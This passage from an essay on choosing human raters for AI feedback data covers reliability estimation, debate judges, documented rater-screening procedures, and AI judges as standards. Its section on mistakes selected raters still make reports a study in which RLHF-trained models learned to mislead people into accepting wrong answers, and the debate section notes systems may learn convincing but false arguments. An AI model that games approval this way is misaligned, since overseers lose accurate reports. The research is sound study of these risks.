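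They tested it on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, who labelled 500 items, with five labels per item. The method's estimates of each rater's reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It recovered the minority's opinions less accurately than the majority's, since some items had few minority raters, but much better than methods that assume a single right answer. These results are promising, but the simulated raters behaved just as the model assumes. Honest raters always gave their group's answer and spammers guessed at random, whereas members of real groups also disagree with each other.

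The requester must also know, or be able to work out, which group each rater belongs to. The relevant groups may not be the obvious ones, since people who like short answers could be of any age or nationality. The method also doesn't show whether a group is mistaken. If everyone in one group thought that people first landed on the Moon in 1968, the method would preserve that answer. Ivey and colleagues cite a finding that conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. Their method would preserve this difference, but the requester would still have to decide whether it is a view to represent or an error to correct.

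A requester can avoid some of this trouble by asking raters both which answer in each pair is more accurate and which they prefer. The Moon landing has only one right date, so it makes sense to remove raters who often get such facts wrong. There is much less reason to remove someone for preferring the curt answer.

Even a panel that keeps raters with minority opinions represents only the people who were on it. About 85% of Jiang and colleagues' raters were American, British or Canadian, so someone who sides with the majority of the 25 votes on a pair of answers may judge quite differently from a typical AI user in India.

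### Finding good judges without known answers

Irving and Askell discuss how to choose judges for debate, a proposed way of training AI. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who may know much less about it decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability. Strong judges could follow an argument to a conclusion they would never have reached alone. If the judges were weak, they would reward arguments that are convincing but wrong, and the systems would learn to produce more of them.

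They admit that this threshold is only an intuition. If it exists, a requester needs to find judges who meet it, without ranking those who do. That sounds like screening out poor workers, which is encouraging, but the threshold could be so high that only the very best people meet it.

Irving and Askell ask whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones at all. A filter might compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or experts. Ideally the filter would work without an independent source of truth, because debate is meant to settle questions whose answers nobody can look up. But researchers need such a source to test whether the filter works. Irving and Askell also warn that any filter might bias the choice of judges.

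One proposal is to start with questions to which the researchers know the answer and the judges don't. Suppose 200 people judge debates about medicine, and the researchers note how often each person's quick verdict matches the one they give after an hour's thought. If the people with the most stable verdicts are right 80% of the time and the rest 70%, stability is a useful filter, at least for medicine. The researchers could then use it to choose judges for questions without known answers.

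That last step depends on whether judging ability carries over from one subject to another. Irving and Askell note that expertise often doesn't, but they think the ability to evaluate an argument might, because it differs from knowing the subject. They hope researchers can find or train "superjudges", as others found superforecasters. Researchers can test this by choosing people who judge medical debates well and seeing how they do on legal ones. If their 10-point lead shrinks to 2, most of it was specific to medicine. But experiments that use questions with known answers can't fully settle how well the same people would judge questions without known answers.

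The closest evidence from crowd work is not encouraging, though it doesn't test how well people judge arguments. The workers whom Nangia and colleagues promoted for writing good questions did poorly at grading other people's questions, and one of the best detectors of AI-written text failed when the text came from a new model.

A judge may also reach a wrong verdict because the task is badly designed. In an informal debate between two experts on theoretical computer science, the layperson present believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In a later debate on another topic, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Two debates are very weak evidence, but a requester who used the first one to screen judges would have rejected people because of a flaw in the task.

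### Raters who know less than the model

*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK government's AI Security Institute's research agenda, considers what happens when an AI model knows more about a task than its raters do. It assumes that each output has a true quality that somebody could know in theory, even if the raters can't see it. For example, raters may have to judge a model's program by reading it, without being able to tell whether it will run.

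Under this assumption, raters can again be judged right or wrong, but it is easier to accept for programs than for moral questions. For questions that involve values, Irving and Askell suggest that the right answer is the one a person would give if they knew their own biases and had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They think the concept of such an answer is meaningful in many cases, but a requester can't use it to grade raters.

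AISI is mainly concerned with systematic errors, which may come from limited attention, biases, flawed reasoning or moral blind spots. Raters can share these errors. If 80% of raters prefer the tidier of two programs but it crashes, the 20% who chose correctly will look like poor raters, as the experts did on the misleading items described earlier.

When raters compare two programs, the requester can run both afterwards and credit the raters who chose the one that worked. These comparisons then serve as control questions that are hard enough to identify the best raters, not just the worst. This method is much less practical for advice about a career or a public policy, where the consequences may take years to appear and depend partly on chance.

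AISI emphasises improving the whole process more than choosing the right people. It asks whether raters would do better if they discussed their choices, took longer or had help from weaker AI systems. It also suggests giving more weight to choices that raters are confident about, and less to raters whose confidence doesn't reliably predict whether they are right.

Equally accurate raters can differ in how informative their confidence is. Suppose two people each choose the better program 75% of the time. One is always sure. The other is sure half the time, and is right on 90% of those choices and 60% of the rest. A requester could rely on the second person's confident choices and send the other pairs to somebody else. But the requester can't tell which person is which without having already run a set of programs to check their choices against.

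## How raters of AI answers have been selected, and what it achieved

AI developers have selected raters based on their agreement with the company's researchers, their qualifications and their writing ability. Developers often report how closely the chosen raters agree, but they rarely compare them with raters who were not screened. Without a comparison of the two groups on something other than the selection test, it is hard to tell whether selection improved the data.

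### OpenAI's summaries

An early OpenAI project went wrong partly because nobody noticed a shortcut that raters may have been taking. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarise text by asking people hired through the company Scale AI to pick the best of four summaries. The model learned mostly to copy from the text. After training on 60,000 of these judgements, it began 78% of its summaries of news articles with the article's first three words. Raters strongly preferred its summaries to ones written by people.

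The raters may have been following their instructions, which were to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying. Copied sentences are usually true, and the researchers found that 29 of 30 news summaries by the model were accurate. But they suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because it was quick. The model learned from judgements as they arrived, so it might already have been trained on a poor rater's choices by the time the researchers identified that person.

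A rater who rewards copying or always picks the longer answer is consistent and agrees with others who do the same, but may disagree with the researchers. When choosing the best of four answers, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired raters only around 40% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Random choices would agree 25% of the time, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.47 and 0.2.

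OpenAI managed its raters much more closely in its next summarisation project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a paid training stage in which raters judged a shared set of summaries, and sometimes learned immediately which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Those raters earned an hourly wage and could discuss hard cases with the researchers in a chat room or on video calls. The researchers dismissed the lowest performers as the project went on.

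This time, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries (kappa about 0.54), and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (kappa about 0.46). Researchers agreed with each other about as often as before, so the task had probably not become much easier, yet raters agreed with them far more often. Something in the new procedure evidently helped, but the study doesn't show whether it was the selection, the training, the hourly pay or the regular conversations.

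Stiennon and colleagues tested one kind of rater selection by its effect on the reward model. Training the model without the raters who agreed least did not help, and leaving out choices that raters were less confident about made it worse.

One possible explanation is that a weak but honest rater still provides some information. If we treat the researchers' choices as correct, count all labels equally and assume mistakes are independent, adding a few labels from another rater helps as long as that rater's q (2 × accuracy − 1, as before) is more than roughly half the average. Raters agreed with researchers on an estimated 73% of the training data, so the average q is 0.46 and the break-even q is 0.23, which is an accuracy of about 62%. Even the least proficient raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons.

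This pool already excluded the worst raters, so the result is not evidence against removing spammers, whose q is 0. But it suggests that after spammers are removed, stricter selection among the remaining raters may do little to improve the reward model.

### Tests of sensitivity, writing and reading

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters would see requests on almost any subject, so the screening concentrated on sensitive content. Candidates flagged text that might upset people, ranked AI answers and wrote replies to sensitive requests. The researchers used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and looked for a score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

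OpenAI also hired a second group, who produced no training data and apparently did not take the screening tests. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. Such comparisons of screened and unscreened raters of AI answers are rare, and there is no sign in this one that screening increased agreement. But it is weak evidence against screening, because people can agree on a mistake, and because OpenAI had chosen the first group largely for noticing sensitive content, which a general measure of agreement would hardly reflect.

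Anthropic used a much lighter procedure. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, invited American workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification to chat with an AI system and choose between two replies at each turn. The researchers evaluated only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They looked mainly at how sophisticated and varied the workers' own messages were, because writing was easier to check than judgement and they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

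When the researchers later measured agreement, they and the raters made the same choice only about 63% of the time. This result, like Nangia and colleagues' experience with promoted workers, gives some reason to doubt that good writers are good judges. But choosing between replies in an open conversation may be harder than comparing summaries. Without knowing how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with each other, it's impossible to tell how much of the gap between 63% and OpenAI's 77% was due to the raters.

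The researchers also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, and spot checks suggested that their data was considerably worse. They say they did not study this systematically, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The data was still good enough to train useful reward models, partly because there was so much of it. If disagreements are random, the information in a label is roughly proportional to q², which is 0.068 for 63% agreement and 0.29 for 77%. Anthropic's 118,000 comparisons of helpfulness would then carry about as much information as 27,000 comparisons at 77% agreement. A requester can either look for better raters or buy four times as many comparisons. But buying more doesn't help with mistakes that raters share, such as the preference Bai and colleagues often saw for answers with broken web links.

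Meta tested candidates more heavily for its Llama 2 model. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes four tests. The first took about 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions covering sensitive topics as well as how to rank and write answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and in the fourth they wrote replies to at least six prompts.

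Suppose that 40 of the questions in the second test had a right answer by Meta's criteria. A candidate who agreed with Meta 70% of the time would have an 11% chance of passing, compared with 59% for one who agreed 80% of the time and 98% for one who agreed 90% of the time. This test would separate good candidates from poor ones far better than an attention check. But Touvron and colleagues describe only the tests, and do not compare the work of people who passed with that of people who failed. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, says it is not known whether the raters who made preference judgements had to take these tests.

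Academic researchers have used cheaper versions of the same idea. For *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), three Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 600 computer-written texts. The researchers kept 56 workers who had done at least five tasks, seldom disagreed strongly with other workers and appeared to spend long enough reading the instructions. Workers also had to stay within one point of one researcher's ratings on 17 randomly chosen tasks.

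This last check may have affected few workers. If each task contained a single text, a worker who did only five tasks would have had about a 13% chance of seeing at least one text that the researcher had rated. Most such workers would then have been judged by their agreement with other workers, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Credentials and specialist vendors

More recent projects often rely on vendors and formal qualifications. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons of AI answers that NVIDIA released for training reward models. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the raters who worked in English, and the translation company Translated supplied the rest. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, experience as a software engineer for programming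 tasks, and fluency in the language for tasks in languages other than English.

The raters' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.89, exceptionally high for preferences. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, the removal of underperforming raters, and filtering the ratings afterwards. But the figure is almost useless for judging the recruitment, because of how the ratings were filtered. Three to five people rated each pair of answers, and the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most. They then discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely.

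If five people flip coins to choose between two answers, at least three will always make the same choice, so keeping the three that agree most would give perfect agreement among people who had not read anything. NVIDIA's raters used a six-point scale and some pairs had fewer than five ratings, so the effect there would be weaker, but it still raises kappa.

It would also be hard to identify the best of these raters from their work on this project alone. The published pairs average only about 20 to 30 ratings per person. If honest raters split 80/20, that is too few to detect even someone who is guessing by measuring their agreement with one other rater. A vendor may have much longer records from other projects, but its customers would have to trust how the vendor uses them.

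The trained reward models are a better, though still indirect, test of what the qualifications achieved. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different parts of the data, then measured how often each picked the correct answer from a pair on the benchmarks RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Training data | Requirement for raters | Pairs in the dataset | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Coding part of JudgeBench |
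|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | No specialist requirement | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Programming | Software engineering experience | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

The raters with degrees produced about a quarter as many comparisons as the general raters, but the reward models trained on each group's comparisons did about equally well overall. Each comparison by a rater with a degree may have been more useful, but the two groups judged different questions, and a reward model may gain little from its last 10,000 comparisons whoever makes them. A fair test would give both groups the same questions.

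The model trained on software engineers' choices did worst of the three at recognising correct code. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 42 pairs. If so, the best and worst models differ by five pairs. Still, Wang and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the result. They had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, whereas the benchmark measures only whether the code works. An expert who follows the instructions may therefore look like a poor judge if the test measures something different.

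Raters' habits can also depend on the vendor. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often called it only slightly better. Wang and colleagues think Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, though the questions also differed.

The reward models differed in how strongly they favoured long answers. A model trained on the English data scored a short correct answer higher than a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was long. For a model trained on the data in other languages, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The raters for the other languages needed fluency but no specialist degree. The difference could be due to the languages, the questions or the raters, but the higher entry requirement for the English raters did not prevent this bias in the English model.

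PLLuM, a Polish project to build language models, directly tested whether its raters agreed with experts. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 people applied for the outside rating jobs. Applicants rated AI answers, corrected faulty ones and briefly justified their decisions. Before starting work, everyone, including the project's own staff, judged 100 examples that experts had already labelled. They received individual feedback, and only those whose agreement with the experts reached a threshold could continue.

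The description of this stage doesn't give the threshold. If each example had a right-or-wrong mark, 100 examples would be enough to distinguish a rater who agrees with experts 80% of the time from one who agrees about 91% or 66% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. They would not be enough to rank a rater at 80% against one at 85%. So the test was well suited to removing people who had misunderstood the guidelines, and it might also have picked out a few very good raters.

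Kocoń and colleagues do not report how the rejected applicants would have performed on later work. A simple way to find out would have been to let a few randomly chosen applicants below the threshold rate extra examples for the usual pay, and compare their answers with the experts'. The feedback is another complication, because some people may have qualified after learning from it.

Asking raters for written reasons might help find good raters as well as bad ones. A rater who always picks the longer answer has to invent some other reason, and an expert can read the explanation. NVIDIA also required raters to justify each choice in one or two sentences. Ziegler and colleagues went further, suggesting that raters describe a summary's problems or propose a correction. Two people might disagree about which problem was worst, but each would probably accept that the other had found a real one.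 However, experts have to spend time reading the explanations, and a rater can have a language model write them.

### What developers and researchers leave out

The procedures above are among the better-documented ones. Chalkidis examined public documents for six families of AI models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Companies usually explained what they asked raters to do, but said little about how they selected and trained them. Disclosure was especially poor in recent documents. The survey was last updated in September 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since.

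This makes it hard to know whether current practice is better than the procedures of 2020 to 2023. Companies may have run good experiments on rater selection and kept the results private. Wang and colleagues note that leading developers still hire human specialists despite having the strongest AI models, which suggests that the developers find specialists useful. But they could still be choosing those specialists badly.

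University research is not much more open. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from language-research conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long computer-written texts. They checked for 20 kinds of information, such as the instructions, payment and number of raters, and counted any mention. The median paper mentioned seven.

About 65% of the papers did not report the platform or other source the raters came from. Only 22% described any procedure for ensuring good ratings, and only 6% described removing poor data. Some researchers will have made checks without mentioning them. The figures are approximate, because the people coding the papers agreed with their two lead researchers on only 81% of yes-or-no questions in a trial of five papers (kappa 0.51). But even if the true share describing a quality procedure were twice as high,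 most papers would still give readers no reason to think that their raters were good.

Among the papers that used more than one rater and gave the number, half also reported how closely the raters agreed. The level of agreement is a poor guide to the benefits of selection, as InstructGPT's two groups of raters show. The most common number of raters was three, so one unusual rater could easily change a paper's conclusions.

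### Mistakes that selected raters still make

Several experiments have tested raters by something other than how often they agree with each other. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate stories, some written by people and some by a language model. The teachers' ratings distinguished the two kinds of story, but the workers' did not, even though the workers had passed strict filters. For stories from the relatively weak models of the time, this is good evidence that relevant experience can matter more than an excellent approval record.

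But the workers did better when they saw a person's story and a model's story together. Their apparent lack of skill therefore came partly from the task, which had given them nothing to compare each story with. A requester who replaced the workers before changing the task might have paid for expertise unnecessarily.

Brief training is a less promising remedy. In *All That's "Human" Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked people whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. Untrained people did no better than chance on text from GPT-3. Detailed instructions, annotated examples and side-by-side comparisons helped only slightly. Russell and colleagues' panel shows that some people are extremely good at a similar task, but the skill may take long experience to acquire.

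Both of these studies tested, directly or indirectly, whether people could recognise a machine's writing, which is different from judging whether an answer is right. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive AI answers were and asked people to mark the errors in them. Tone affected how many factual errors people reported, and assertive answers seemed more accurate than they were. People also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preferences.

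A requester could test for this weakness by planting pairs of answers in which the confident one contains a known error and the hesitant one is correct. Careful people can fail such a test, so it could help identify the best fact-checkers as well as the worst.

The errors can become harder to spot as training continues. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied this using reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks with known right answers. The researchers trained models to produce answers that would win approval, then had people judge the results under a time limit. The models became better at convincing people but not at the tasks, so people accepted wrong answers more often than before.

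A rater's test score can go out of date even if the rater doesn't change. Suppose someone catches 80% of a model's errors at the start. If training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss, the same person may catch only half of the errors that remain. They would still score 80% on a test built from the model's earlier answers. Requesters would need to keep adding errors from the newest model to the test, and experts would have to find those errors first.

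### AI judges as a standard for raters

AI models can also compare answers at low cost, so a requester could use a model's choices as an answer key and remove the people who disagree with it. Data in *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) show both the appeal and the danger of this method. Three doctoral students and six AI models each judged pairs of Chinese answers to a sample of 300 prompts.

The models agreed with each other on 90% to 96% of pairs, and the students on 77% to 80%. The table compares the three students by different standards.

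| Student | Average agreement with the other two | Agreement with GPT-4 | Average agreement with the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77.7% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Second | 79.3% | 88.6% | 87.5% |
| Third | 78.3% | 83.6% | 83.2% |

The students score almost the same when measured by their agreement with each other, but the second scores about 10 points higher than the first when measured by agreement with GPT-4. The second student may really have been the best judge. The formula for three workers, which uses only the students' agreement with each other, also ranks this student highest, with estimated accuracies of 86%, 90% and 87% for the three students. But with 300 pairs, differences this small could easily be luck, and the formula is only approximate here because the students could also call a pair a tie.

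The second student may instead have shared the models' tastes. The six models may have agreed so closely because they were all good judges or because they had similar biases, and these figures don't show which. All six date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may agree with people more or less often.

Suppose an AI judge is right on 85% of pairs and makes its mistakes independently of people. A guesser will agree with it on 50% of pairs, an ordinary rater who is right 80% of the time will agree on 71%, and an excellent rater who is right 95% of the time will agree on 81.5%. About 56 pairs are enough to separate the guesser from the ordinary rater. This could be a cheap way to screen out poor raters, since it needs no expert labels.

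Agreement with an AI judge is a much riskier way to select the best raters. Somebody who copies the judge's choices will agree with it 100% of the time and rank above an excellent rater. Even among honest people, the requester will favour those who make the same mistakes as the judge. If the judge is biased towards long answers, the raters selected this way will be too, and their ratings will appear to confirm that the judge is right.

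Wang and colleagues point out that RewardBench, once a popular benchmark for reward models, used GPT-4 to decide some of the right answers, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 is also known to rate its own answers above those of other models. A requester who used GPT-4 to choose raters for a new model might therefore select people who liked answers in GPT-4's style.

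Researchers increasingly use people to check AI judges, which makes the quality of the raters more important. Mei and colleagues estimate that at one major conference, the share of papers on long texts that used both people and AI to judge the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. They saw no obvious improvement in how these papers described their human raters. If researchers report that an AI judge agrees with people 80% of the time but don't describe those people, readers can't tell whether the other 20% were the judge's mistakes or the raters'.

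A better use of AI judges may be to find the pairs that need an expert. If the ordinary rater and the AI judge from the earlier example make independent mistakes, they agree on 71% of pairs, and about 96% of those shared choices are right. An expert who correctly settled the other 29% would bring overall accuracy to 97%, and the requester would not have to decide whether the rater or the AI judge was better.

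The benefit shrinks if the rater and the AI judge make the same mistakes. Suppose they both always get the same 10% of pairs wrong, but keep their overall accuracies of 80% and 85%. They now disagree on only 14% of pairs, and accuracy after the expert's corrections is 89%. A slightly less accurate rater whose mistakes differ from the AI judge's could therefore be more useful than a more accurate rater who makes the same mistakes as the judge. Selecting people for their agreement with the judge would discard the raters whose mistakes differ.

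This is part of the reasoning behind a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers have founded to build judges that combine people and AI. They expect people to keep some strengths that AI lacks, even as AI overtakes them at most tasks, and they plan to publish a ranking of judges so that others can compare methods. One objection is that ranking judges requires trustworthy verdicts to score them against. Such verdicts may be available for whether a program runs or crashes, but reasonable people may disagree about cultural bias or unhealthy dependence on an AI companion. In those cases, the founders would have to choose whose opinion counts before they could say which judge was best.
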